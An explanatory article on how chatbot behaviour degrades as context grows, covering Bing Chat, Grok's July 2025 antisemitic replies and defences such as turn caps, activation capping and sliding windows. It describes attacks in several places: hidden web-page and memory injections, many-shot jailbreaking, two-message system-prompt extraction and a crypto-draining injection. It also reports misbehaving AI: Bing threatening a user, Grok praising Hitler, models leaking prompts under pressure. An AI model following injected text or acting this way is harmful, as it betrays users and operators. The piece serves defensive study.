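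Von Hagen later asked Bing Chat what it thought of him, and whether protecting its rules mattered more than not harming him. The bot searched the web, mentioned his tweets about the leaked instructions, called him a potential threat and wrote "I will not harm you unless you harm me first". This was probably its first reply of the session, because it began "Hello, this is Bing", an introduction that the leaked instructions limited to the start of a conversation. A provocative question and some search results were apparently enough to produce a threat without any earlier argument.

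Web pages could also contain instructions for the bot. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, tested this through a sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser that let Bing Chat read the user's open page. They made a web page and put instructions in it where a visitor would not see them. In one test, a researcher posing as an ordinary user asked about the next day's weather. The bot answered, then asked about the user's plans and job, and after learning a name it urged the user to follow a suspicious link. In the published excerpts, this took about four user messages, fewer than even the original cap allowed. The researchers also tested Bing Chat's three tone settings, which Microsoft added after 17 February, so at least some of their attacks worked while a cap was in force.

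Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a jailbreak directly, but Greshake and colleagues found that the same kind of text worked when it came from a web page. In most cases, Bing Chat then followed the hidden instructions for the rest of the session. A cap on conversation length could limit how long this lasted, and clearing the context would remove the page's text from the history. But if the user kept the page open, the application could send the text to the model again at the start of the next session.

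Clearing a session helps only if the application keeps no other copy of the injected text. Greshake and colleagues showed this with their own test chatbot, which could save notes between sessions. Hidden instructions led it to store part of the attack in its notes. After a reset, it behaved normally until the user asked it to recall their last conversation. It then read the stored text and followed the instructions again.

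## How models behave as a conversation grows longer

Microsoft blamed long sessions for Bing Chat's strange replies. Researchers have since found that models get worse in several ways as a conversation or a single prompt grows, and that some of this decline appears by the second message. The content of the text often matters more than its length.

### Ordinary requests spread over several messages

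In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when users who mean no harm explain a task bit by bit. They took 600 instructions from existing tests and split each into parts. The instructions covered Python code, database queries, commands to other software, school arithmetic, table captions and document summaries. One arithmetic problem asks how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before the boy is ready for the snowball fight, then supplies the other facts one message at a time.

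Fifteen models attempted each task ten times in each of three forms: the original instruction, its parts listed in a single message, and its parts spread over several messages. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user. Across more than 200,000 simulated conversations, the models scored 39% lower on average when the parts were spread over several messages than when they received the original instruction. They scored only about 5% lower with the single-message list, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

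The researchers measured aptitude as a model's 90th-percentile score over the ten attempts, and unreliability as the gap between its 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. The best and worst attempts at the same split instruction were about 50 points apart. The models could often still do the work, but they did it much less consistently. Reducing the randomness in how a model picks its words did not help much with split instructions. At the lowest setting, GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 17.8 points to 2.8 on the original instructions, but only from 41.0 to 31.8 on the split ones.

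Laban and colleagues traced much of the problem to the models' own replies. The models tended to answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely on those answers when new facts arrived. In the snowball problem, a model given the rate and the target, but not the melting, might answer three hours. The right answer is five, because melting reduces the boy's gain to 12 snowballs an hour. But by the time the user mentions the melting, the wrong answer is already in the context. This is a form of context contamination that can occur when a user simply explains a problem gradually.

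Researchers split each of 31 instructions into two to eight parts and gave them to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini one message at a time. Both models became much less reliable when an instruction was spread over just two messages, and splitting it further made little difference. A cap of five turns, like Bing Chat's first one, would therefore not have prevented this loss of reliability.

Clearing the conversation can help if the user carries the facts over. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 out of 100 when the parts of the task came in separate messages. Adding a final message that restated all the parts raised the score to 76.6, while giving the same list in a fresh conversation raised it to 90.9. Both versions contained the same facts, so the 14-point difference is a fair measure of the harm done by the old exchange. For GPT-4o-mini the difference was 18 points. If anything, these figures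 understate the harm, because each conversation received the score of its best answer, which gave longer conversations extra chances (conference version, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026). Restating the earlier parts in every message, which an application could do automatically, helped GPT-4o less, raising its score to 65.3.

In early 2026 Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onwards. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%, and that some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because The Decoder describes the new baseline as the list in a single message, and the 2025 loss against that baseline was about 36%. The researchers recommend that users whose conversation has gone wrong ask the model to summarise their requests, and start again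 from that summary.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute this explanation, arguing that the models lose no ability and that the trouble comes from a gap between what users mean and what the models take them to mean. A method they designed on this basis significantly reduced the drop in performance across several models. Their account fits the small drop in aptitude. It also fits the finding that two messages are enough to cause the drop in performance, because a request can be incomplete however short the conversation is. But old answers remain a problem, since GPT-4o still did worse with a complete list when its earlier attempts were in the context.

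How much of this applies to a public bot depends on what people ask it. A visitor who asks a library's bot about Sunday opening and then about renewals is asking two complete questions, and Laban and colleagues found that models perform better in such conversations than when a task is explained gradually. A customer who describes a fault with a washing machine over six messages is closer to their experiment. Their simulated users were unusually cooperative, always supplying every fact in the end and never changing their minds, so the researchers expect performance to drop more with real users.

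### Drift from the operator's instructions

An operator also needs to know whether the bot keeps following the system prompt. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this by having two copies of the same model, each with a different system prompt, talk to each other for eight rounds. For example, one copy might be told to answer everything in French and the other to be very joyful.

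The researchers measured how well the first copy was following its instruction at a given round by going back to that point in the transcript, replacing the other copy's message with a test question, such as what a tourist might do in London, and generating a new answer. A short program scored the answer from 0 to 1, in this case by estimating how likely it was to be in French. The full set contained 100 system prompts, which covered languages, characters, answer formats, facts to remember and multiple-choice answers. Because programs did the scoring, the results do not depend on another model's grading.

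In 200 conversations between two copies of the same model, each with its own system prompt, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its prompt, and the drift was significant within eight rounds. GPT-3.5 also drifted. The LLaMA model even began to follow the other copy's prompt, which it had never seen, after reading only the messages that copy wrote. A chatbot can pick up a user's manner in the same way, without being told to. Microsoft similarly reported that Bing Chat tended to match its users' tone.

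Li and colleagues suspected that the model's attention was the cause. When a transformer writes a token, each of its attention components assigns weights to all the earlier tokens, and the weights add up to 1. If the weights were equal, the system prompt's share of the attention would match its share of the text. In the library example from the first section, without retrieved pages, the system prompt makes up 92% of the first request and 12% of the twentieth. Real attention is less even. In one component of a smaller LLaMA model, the system prompt's share of the attention stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply when the next turn began. The researchers offer a mathematical explanation for this pattern. In a simplified transformer, text that the model writes stays close to the system prompt in the space where the model represents meaning, while text from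 outside can point in new directions.

They tested a remedy called split-softmax, which gives the system prompt more attention. If the prompt's share of the attention weights is π, the method raises it to π<sup>k</sup>, where k is between 0 and 1, and shrinks the other weights so that the total is still 1. With k at 0.5, a share of 10% becomes about 32%. They compared this with repeating the system prompt before users' messages, and with running the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerating the difference. This last method worked very well in the first round but not in long conversations. Split-softmax worked best early on, and repetition worked best in the later rounds, although it used up a lot of the context window.

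All three methods reduced the model's score on a test of general knowledge, and stronger settings reduced it further. An operator who rents a model through a company's service usually can't change its attention, so in practice repetition is the available remedy. The evidence for the attention theory is incomplete because Li and colleagues showed that drift and falling attention occur together, but not that one causes the other. Both models they tested date from 2023, before developers began to train models to rank the system prompt above users' messages. The later tests by McCauley and colleagues used a single user message, so they can't show how far that training prevents drift.

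### Drift from the assistant's character

When Bing Chat declared its love, it seemed to have become a different character, not just to have forgotten an instruction. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of change inside three models with public weights: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic or held fellowships there.

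Researchers had three models each play 275 characters, including a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and answer the same 240 questions as each one. They recorded each model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while it writes, both when it played a character and when it answered as itself. The main difference between characters was similar in all three models. Roles such as evaluator and consultant were at one end, near the model's normal behaviour, and bards and ghosts were at the other. The researchers defined the "assistant axis" as the model's average activation when answering as itself minus its average activation when playing characters. A reply's position on this axis gives a rough measure of how close the model is to its normal behaviour.

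Next, the researchers had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. In coding and writing conversations, the models drifted slightly but stayed in their normal range. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI itself, they moved much further towards the other end. This pattern held for all three models tested and all three that played users. Length alone doesn't seem to explain the drift, because the models would then have drifted as much in coding conversations as in therapy-like ones.

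The researchers also checked whether a reply's position on the axis depended more on the latest message or on the model's earlier position. Across 15,000 user messages, the meaning of the latest message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Checklists, technical questions and requests to edit a text kept the model near its usual behaviour, while emotional disclosures and demands that it reflect on its own nature moved it away.

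Roose's questions to Bing Chat about its shadow self were of the second kind. Some of the variation remains unexplained, and users' messages depend on what came before. A turn cap can therefore reduce this kind of drift by giving users fewer turns to work up to such subjects, but limiting the subjects would address the cause more directly.

Lu and colleagues had models answer a first question while playing a character, such as an angel or a demon, then asked a harmful second question. The further the first reply was from the models' usual assistant character, the more often the second reply was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The choice of character also mattered, as the demon gave more harmful answers than the angel even though both were about equally far from the assistant.

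Their remedy, activation capping, prevents the activations from moving too far along the axis. If h is the activation in one layer of the model, v the axis and τ the chosen limit, the change is

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

The expression ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h on the axis. With an axis of length 1 and a limit of 5, the formula leaves a position of 7 unchanged, because the smaller of 7 − 5 and 0 is 0. It raises a position of 3 to 5 by adding 2 in the direction of the axis. The researchers set the limit at the 25th percentile of the recorded positions, which is about where the ordinary assistant lies. They applied it to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

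With these settings, capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on 1,100 jailbreaks that asked the model to play a character. It did not lower scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts, and capping mitigated this as well. Many of the jailbreaks still worked, however. Without capping, they had succeeded 65 to 89% of the time across the three models, so after a 60% cut about a quarter to a third would still succeed.

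Capping also needs access to the model's internals, and a public bot that answers in whatever language people use may need its limit adjusted for each one. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that limits set on English conversations for Qwen 3 32B do not transfer to other languages. The model's normal behaviour in another language can lie at a different point on the English axis, so the English limit might alter harmless replies or fail to catch real drift.

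### Many examples in one long prompt

A hostile user can fill the context with one long prompt instead of a long conversation. In many-shot jailbreaking, the prompt contains many examples of unwanted behaviour, which make the model more likely to continue in the same way. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024), an Anthropic-led study, tested this on Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. On requests for harmful content, five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, while 256 worked consistently. The rate of harmful answers was still rising when the prompts reached about 70,000 tokens.

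The increase followed a regular pattern:

−E[log P] = C · n<sup>−α</sup> + K

Here P is the probability of a particular harmful answer, n is the number of examples, and E is the average over harmful requests. The left side is the negative log probability, which is large when the answer is unlikely and 0 when it is certain. C sets the model's initial resistance, α sets how quickly that resistance falls as examples are added, and K is its lower limit.

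Suppose that K is 0 and α is 0.5. Quadrupling the number of examples then halves the negative log probability, because 4<sup>−0.5</sup> is one half. For an answer with a probability of 1%, the negative log probability falls from about 4.6 to 2.3, which corresponds to a probability of 10%. Quadrupling the examples again raises the probability to 32%.

Training can make the model more resistant by raising C. The table gives invented figures for a model before and after training that doubles C but leaves α unchanged.

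| Examples in the prompt | Probability before training | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 64 | 10% | 1% |
| 256 | 32% | 10% |
| 1,024 | 56% | 32% |

With 16 examples, the trained model looks a hundred times safer. But an attacker can restore the old probability of a harmful answer by using four times as many examples, if they fit in the prompt. Anil and colleagues found the same pattern in practice. Standard safety training raised the starting resistance without reducing the exponent α, so it did not prevent harmful answers at every length. Larger models had higher exponents, so their resistance fell faster.

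The same kind of curve described how models learn harmless tasks from examples in a prompt. An operator may well want that ability, for instance to show a support bot several sample answers whose style it should follow. Anil and colleagues warn that if both effects depend on the same mechanism inside the model, it may be hard to remove one without damaging the other.

At the start of 2023, a typical context window held about 4,000 tokens, and by April 2024 some held a million or more. Anthropic's research summary *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) says that limiting the context window would be the simplest way to prevent the attack entirely, but the company preferred a solution that let users keep the benefits of longer inputs. It had more success checking and modifying prompts before they reached the model, which in one case cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%.

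Limiting the length of each message would make a general-purpose assistant much less useful, because people could not give it long reports to read. It would barely affect a library's help bot, since hardly anyone needs thousands of tokens to ask about story hour. The bot's operator can set this limit without changing the model's context window. Capping the number of turns would not stop the attack, because the whole attack fits into one turn.

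Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, challenged the view that training can't change the exponent. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples, some showing it recovering from many-shot jailbreaking prompts by answering properly and others containing ordinary conversations. They combined this training with input sanitisation, in which the application removes from the user's text any special markers that separate the user's messages from the model's.

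Sanitisation and training each slowed the decline in the model's resistance as the number of examples grew, and on some sets of test questions the decline disappeared. With 48 examples, the most that reliably fitted, the original model was highly vulnerable, and training essentially eliminated the harmful answers. The trained model also refused fewer harmless requests than the original and could still hold a conversation and learn from examples. Many defences involve a worse trade-off, but this result comes from a single small model.

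The main limitation is that the tests used short contexts. Ackerman and Panickssery give the model's context window as 8,192 tokens, far below the 70,000 that Anil and colleagues had reached. Even in these short contexts, resistance declined slightly on one set of questions, and the researchers project that the defence would begin to fail at about 256 examples, or roughly 32,000 tokens. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025), Kim, Lee and colleagues tested contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. They found that length was the main factor in whether attacks worked and that models' safety behaviour became less consistent as the context grew.

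Training and a short context therefore complement each other. An operator who passes the model at most 8,000 tokens stays within the range where Ackerman and Panickssery's defence held. The projection also implies about 125 tokens per example, so a 500-token message limit would leave room for only four. Five had no effect on Claude 2.0, although the two studies used different models and questions. Anil and colleagues found that combining the method with some other jailbreaks reduced the number of examples needed, so a length limit can't be the only defence.

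### Leaked instructions after two messages

Short limits do much less against a user who asks again. *Prompt Leakage effect and defense strategies for multi-turn LLM interactions* (Agarwal, Fabbri and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models as question-answering bots for news, finance, law and medicine. Each bot's prompt contained instructions and two background documents. A simulated attacker asked an ordinary question along with a request to reveal this material, then sent a second message that challenged the first answer and repeated the request.

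The first message obtained some of the material in 17.7% of attempts on average, and the second in 86.2%. For GPT-4, the rate rose from 1.6% to 99.9%. The published averages appear to leave out one of the ten models, Claude 1.3. Including it raises them only slightly, to 18.6% and 87.6%.

The researchers varied the two messages in a smaller set of tests to find out what caused the jump. The averages here are the published ones.

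| First message | Second message | Average leakage | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and request | None yet | 17.5% | 0.5% |
| Question and request | Request repeated | 47.2% | 22.5% |
| Question only | Challenge and request | 57.5% | 46.0% |
| Question and request | Challenge and request | 86.5% | 100.0% |

Every second message came at the same point in the conversation, yet leakage ranged from 47.2% to 86.5%. Much of the rise therefore came from what the attacker wrote. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the effect of the challenge to sycophancy, a model's tendency to give way when a user disagrees with it. With the same second message, average leakage was 29 percentage points higher when the first message had also contained a request. An application that dropped the first exchange might remove that extra risk, but the result for an innocent first question suggests that a good deal of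 leakage would remain.

Bing Chat's original cap allowed five turns, and this attack needed only two. Other defences worked better. Explicitly telling the seven commercial models to keep the prompt confidential was the most effective single defence against the second message. When the researchers combined all the defences that don't require retraining the model, average leakage from those models fell to 5.3%. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the rates are weak evidence of how current ones behave. An operator can easily repeat the two-message test on its own bot.

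## Grok's replies on X in July 2025

Most of the experiments on long conversations involve one user and one bot. On a social network, many people write the text that a bot reads, often without knowing that a bot will read it. In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic replies on X, formerly Twitter. xAI said faulty instructions had made the bot follow earlier posts, including extremist ones, in the threads it was answering.

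### A bot inside other people's threads

Anyone on X can call on Grok by tagging it in a post. The bot then replies publicly in the same thread, often in under 450 characters, according to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*

Most requests to Grok are about something already in the thread. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) collected 169,137 requests from March to May 2025 and found that 79.8% were replies within existing threads. In 17.8% of requests, users asked Grok to verify a claim, for example with "Is this true?" That question makes no sense without the post above it, so the application has to include that post in the context, whoever wrote it.

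### Sixteen hours in July

On 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had significantly improved Grok. Around that weekend, the company changed Grok's published system prompt. The new version told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims as long as they were substantiated (Fortune, 2025).

At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, xAI made another change. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that an update to code "upstream" of the bot had unexpectedly added a set of old instructions to what the model received. The update was live for 16 hours, until xAI stopped the bot's replies on 8 July.

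In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character. In one case, a troll account using the name Cindy Steinberg had posted abuse about children killed by flooding in Texas. Czopek recounts that when a user asked which historical figure would best deal with this, Grok named Hitler. According to the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), published by Senator Hickenlooper's office, Grok repeated one antisemitic trope more than 100 times in an hour.

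xAI's statement appeared on the night of 11 to 12 July on Grok's own account. That raised the question of who had written it, since a language model can't reliably explain its own behaviour. Ha (2025), in *xAI apologizes for Grok’s extremist & antisemitic posts*, concluded that it appeared to be an official company statement and not the bot's own output.

### How xAI traced the problem to three lines

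The statement, part of which Willison (2025) reproduced, blamed three of the added instructions:

- The bot should speak bluntly, even if this upset anyone who cared about political correctness.
- "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response."
- The bot should reply "just like a human", keep its reply engaging and not repeat information from the original post.

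According to xAI, these lines sometimes made the bot ignore its core values to be engaging. They also made it reinforce views users had already expressed in a thread, including hate speech. The company singled out the instruction about tone and context, which made the bot put consistency with earlier posts ahead of responding responsibly or refusing.

xAI said it had found the lines through "multiple ablations and experiments". In an ablation, engineers remove one part of a system, leave everything else unchanged and run the same inputs again. If the bad behaviour becomes rarer, the part they removed contributed to it. xAI published no figures, but an invented example shows how this works. Suppose that a library's bot answers in public threads, and engineers test it on 100 threads that contain insults.

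| Instructions given to the bot | Rude replies in 100 threads |
|---|---|
| All of them | 40 |
| All except "match the tone of the post" | 5 |
| All except "sound like a person" | 25 |
| All except "give opening hours in full" | 40 |

Of the 40 rude replies, removing the line about tone prevents 35, and removing the line about sounding like a person prevents 15. These add up to more than 40 because some of the replies depend on both lines. Removing the line about opening hours makes no difference.

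Removing one line at a time can miss a cause. If either of two lines is enough to make the bot rude, the engineers have to remove both to see the effect. The example also uses the same model in every row, so it shows which lines affect that model, but not whether a differently trained model would have stayed polite with all of them in place.

### Contamination without a command

If a chatbot is told to reflect the tone of a post, the post's writer sets the tone of the reply. Suppose one person complains on a social network about cyclists outside the library, and a second agrees in cruder terms. A third asks the library's bot whether there are bike racks. If the bot has been told to match the thread's tone, it may answer with a sneer about cyclists, even though the only person who addressed it was polite.

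This is context contamination, unlike a February 2025 incident that Willison classed as indirect prompt injection. Somebody had planted a command in public text, and when a user later asked Grok about a made-up name, Grok found the text and wrote a haiku as instructed. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) describes another injection, in which a post led Grok and a second bot to transfer cryptocurrency tokens worth at least $150,000.

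According to xAI's account of the July incident, earlier posts could influence Grok's replies just by expressing a view in a certain tone. A filter that looked for commands would not have stopped those posts, because they contained none. Training the model to put its operator's instructions above other people's would not have prevented the incident either, because the model was already following an instruction from its operator.

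On X, a person who asks Grok a question may have written none of the posts that shape its answer, whereas Bing Chat, which also picked up its users' tone, was responding to a user who had written one side of the conversation. Zvi Mowshowitz's *No, Grok, No* reproduces a thread that began with a viral post hinting that films become almost impossible to enjoy "once you know". A second user asked Grok what the post meant, and it listed supposed ideological biases in Hollywood. A third asked if this was true, and it said yes. A fourth asked if a particular group was responsible, and it named Jewish executives. When the third user asked their neutral question, the context already contained the viral post and Grok's own answer. The fourth user's question was leading, so the earlier posts alone don't explain the last reply.

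Grok also copied people's tone at other times. *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) collected 182,707 public threads from March to early October 2025. An automatic classifier flagged 366 of Grok's replies (0.09%) as toxic, and three people reviewed them. In most of the toxic replies, either a user had told Grok to play a character or Grok had adopted a user's aggressive or profane style.

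The true rate was probably higher, because X was deleting Grok's offensive posts. Migliarini and colleagues warn that the worst failures may have disappeared before they collected the data. The classifier found no attacks on people's identity, even though the period included 8 July.

In *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of chatbot conversations, those with more toxic user messages also had more toxic replies on every platform measured. This is only a correlation, and some subjects may draw harsh language from both users and chatbots.

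### Whether the three lines were enough

Outsiders could not check xAI's explanation. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* (2025), Willison noted that the line about offending people did not appear in the history of xAI's published prompts, so it was unclear when Grok had last used it. xAI called the instructions deprecated, so Grok had presumably used them before. If they had not caused similar replies then, something else must also have changed.

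The published prompt may have caused the replies. Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* reports that after the incident people noticed xAI had deleted the line about politically incorrect claims. Mowshowitz quotes a user who pointed to a larger change two days earlier, which had removed advice to be cautious about posts on X and web search results. Without that advice, Grok may have been more likely to treat claims in a thread as true. Mowshowitz also describes biased answers that came before the worst replies. If some of these appeared before the update on the night of 7 July, the update can't have caused them.

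The New York Times tested how changes to the published prompt affected Grok's answers. According to The Decoder, by 11 July the updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, but those on social issues such as abortion still leaned left. A few lines in the prompt could therefore shift the bot's politics, but this shift was much less extreme than praise for Hitler.

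Other critics suspected the model's training. Solomon Messing, a New York University researcher who used to work at Twitter, told Engadget that a change in training was a more likely explanation than a system prompt. Mowshowitz was very confident that adding the line about politically incorrect claims to the prompts of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have caused anything similar. Neither man reported a test, and both commented before xAI named the three lines, so their doubts concern the published prompt. But xAI's ablations, as described, could not rule out training as a cause, because removing instructions doesn't test the model's training.

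Some evidence supports xAI's account. Mowshowitz notes that, by all reports, the private version of Grok behaved normally while the public one did not. If both used the same model, its training can't be the whole explanation. But a private chat has no strangers' posts in it, so the comparison can't show whether the instructions or the posts caused the difference.

Musk also attributed the replies to Grok being "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. Messing thought this explained some of the replies but not all of them. Some may have resulted from ordinary prompt injections, because a message to Grok can contain invisible instructions that don't show in a screenshot.

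These explanations are compatible. In *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, Read thought it likely that a badly worded prompt and new training data had both played a part, and suggested that the bot was also trying to be like Musk. If xAI described its tests accurately, they are good evidence that the three lines contributed, but much weaker evidence that the same lines would have had this effect on any model.

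### What reading fewer posts would have done

xAI did not report testing the bot with fewer posts in its context, so the likely effect has to be worked out by reasoning. Imagine a thread of ten posts in which only the third is hateful. A user replies to the tenth and asks Grok whether it is true. If the application passes on only the tenth post and the question, the bot never reads the hateful post and has no hateful tone to match.

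If the user replies directly to the third post, the application has to include that post, because the question is about it. The instruction about tone refers to "the post", so it still applies. A shorter context could even make the reply worse by leaving out posts by people who had objected to the hateful post.

The second situation is probably common, since people have good reason to ask about a post that looks false or outrageous. Many threads are also too short to contain much distant text to remove. In Migliarini and colleagues' collection, the most common length was three turns, although a few threads had thousands.

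Reading less would also make the bot less useful. Bobek and colleagues classed 12.5% of requests as debate, including questions such as "Who is right?" The latest post alone may not show what the argument is about, whether a reply is sarcastic, or whom "he" refers to. An operator can choose which posts to keep in several ways, but each leaves out something a user might ask about.

A shorter context might have helped more with Grok's own earlier replies. CBS News reported that Grok several times admitted misidentifying the person it called Cindy Steinberg, but then returned to the antisemitic comments, sometimes in the same conversation. If its earlier replies were in the context, they could have made it more likely to post similar comments. Removing them would have prevented this, but would also have removed the admissions of error.

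### The repair and later incidents

xAI said that it had deleted the old instructions, reworked the system and tested it on simulations of the threads that had triggered the replies. It also published a new prompt. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, this told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from X users, as well as from the media, were biased. The bot could still read a whole thread, but it now had an instruction to distrust the opinions in it. The line about politically incorrect claims returned, with a new requirement for empirical evidence.

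The company had also said on 8 July that it was taking action to block hate speech before Grok posted it. Checking a finished reply can work whether the problem comes from an instruction, a thread or the model's training. UNB reported that Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, thought that the model probably needed retraining and that changing prompts or adding filters would not fully solve the problem.

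The July replies soon affected Grok again. Grok 4, a newer model released on 9 July, had no surname, so it searched the web when users asked for one. It found the viral meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", which led to more undesirable answers. xAI changed the prompt again, according to a company statement quoted by Willison. Clearing a user's conversation would not have prevented these answers, because the meme came from the web search.

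In November 2025, Grok falsely claimed that the crematoria at Auschwitz had been built for disinfection. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025) report that it was answering questions in a thread under a post by a convicted French Holocaust denier. Other people's posts may have contaminated its reply, but in May, before the July update, Grok had also questioned the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust, so the November claim may have had another cause. According to DW, Grok later said that its post was wrong and had been deleted.

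## Four ways to shorten what a bot remembers

A shorter context might have helped Grok, depending on which posts the operator would have left out. An application can clear the whole history at intervals, keep only the latest messages, replace old messages with a summary, or keep a separate history for each user.

### One group chat, four methods

Suppose a library's reading group shares a chat with the library's bot. The chat has reached 40 messages of 100 tokens each, and the system prompt adds 200 tokens to every request. Every fifth message is a question to the bot, and the bot replies in the next one, so it wrote messages 6, 11, 16, 21, 26, 31 and 36. In message 3, a member called Ana said she uses a wheelchair and can't manage stairs. In message 12, Ben joked that the upstairs reading room now has a lift, which it doesn't. In message 40, Ana asks the bot which room the group should book.

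If the application sends the whole history, the model receives 4,200 tokens, including messages 3 and 12, and may well recommend the upstairs room because of the lift. To give a good answer, the model should receive message 3 but not message 12.

With a turn cap of four, the application clears the history after the bot's fourth reply, much as Bing Chat made users clear theirs after five turns. That reply is message 21, so the model receives Ana's question with messages 22 to 40, a total of 2,100 tokens. The reset removes Ben's joke, which had been in the context for two replies, but it also removes the mention of Ana's wheelchair. The protection also depends on timing. If Ben had made his joke in message 22, just after the reset, it would still be in the context when Ana asked her question.

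A sliding window keeps the ten latest messages, including the new one, and drops the oldest whenever another arrives. The model never receives more than 1,200 tokens, however long the chat becomes. Ana's message leaves the window when message 13 arrives. Ben's joke leaves when message 22 arrives, so it is again in the context for two replies. The window drops messages by age, regardless of importance, so for a while it contains the false claim about the lift but not the reason the claim matters.

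An application that uses summaries keeps messages in full until it has 20, then asks a model to condense the oldest ten and any earlier summary into a new 200-token summary. This happens at messages 20, 30 and 40. For Ana's question, the model receives the summary, the ten latest messages and the system prompt, a total of 1,400 tokens. Ben's exact words are in the context for three replies before the second summary replaces them. His claim remains after that only if the summary includes it, and Ana's need remains only if all three summaries include it.

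With a separate history for each user, the application sends only the messages of the person asking and the bot's replies to them. If Ana wrote messages 3, 10, 25 and 40, and the bot answered her in messages 11 and 26, the model receives 800 tokens. The context leaves out Ben's joke and includes Ana's mention of her wheelchair, provided that the application also stores messages that weren't addressed to the bot. But the bot can no longer follow the group's discussion. If Ana asks whether a date somebody else suggested is free, the bot doesn't know which date she means. Ben's joke also remains in his own history, so the bot may still tell him in front of everyone that the room has a lift.

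| Method | Tokens sent for Ana's question | Replies written with message 12 in the context | Message 3 at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | 4,200 | 6, including the answer to Ana | Present |
| Reset after four turns | 2,100 | 2 | Gone after message 21 |
| Last ten messages | 1,200 | 2 | Gone from message 13 |
| Summary and recent messages | 1,400 | 3, and perhaps more through the summary | Depends on three summaries |
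| History for each user | 800 | None of those to Ana | Present |

Developers already offer versions of these methods. According to the OpenAI reference guide quoted in *Conversations API*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a request whose input exceeds the context window fails by default, but a setting called "auto" drops items from the beginning of the conversation instead. *Context Management*, from the developer platform CloudBase, describes the same two options. Both options act only when the model's window is full, so an operator who wants a window of ten messages has to program it.

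OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, combines several methods. According to its *Session management deep dive*, OpenClaw summarises old messages but keeps recent ones in full, and by default it starts a new session after 4 am each day. Users can also reset the session by hand or have it reset after a period without messages. Each group has one shared history. All private messages to the bot also share a single history by default, which OpenClaw describes as fine when only one person uses it. An operator who opened the bot to the public would need to change that default, or the bot would have one stranger's private messages in its context when it answered the next.

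### How the bot's own replies outlast the window

The reset and the sliding window both left Ben's joke in the context for two replies. The reset then removed the joke and those replies together, but the window dropped the joke first. Suppose that in message 16 the bot suggests meeting upstairs because there is a lift. When it writes message 26, the joke has left the window, but messages 16 and 21 are still in it, so the bot may repeat the claim. If it does, it could repeat the claim again in message 31 or 36, which are both in the window when it answers Ana. The bot could therefore tell her about the lift 29 messages after Ben invented it.

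Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found signs of this effect with legitimate instructions. When they inserted a user's standing instruction at the start of long, finished transcripts and kept only the last five turns, the instruction survived in at most 0.4% of cases. They then used 126 instructions from real coding tasks, which the agents had seen while they worked. The same window preserved 17.5% of these, because some agents had restated the instruction. A false claim can presumably outlast a window in the same way.

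A simple model shows when this chain is likely to end. Suppose each affected reply stays in the context for the next w replies, and each of those picks up the contamination from it with probability q. One affected reply then contaminates wq others on average. If wq is below 1, the contamination tends to die out, because each generation of affected replies is smaller on average than the one before. The table compares two windows when q is 0.1.

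| | w = 5 | w = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of replies that one affected reply affects | 0.5 | 2 |
| Chance that it affects none | 0.9<sup>5</sup> = 59% | 0.9<sup>20</sup> = 12% |
| Average number affected in the third generation | 0.125 | 8 |

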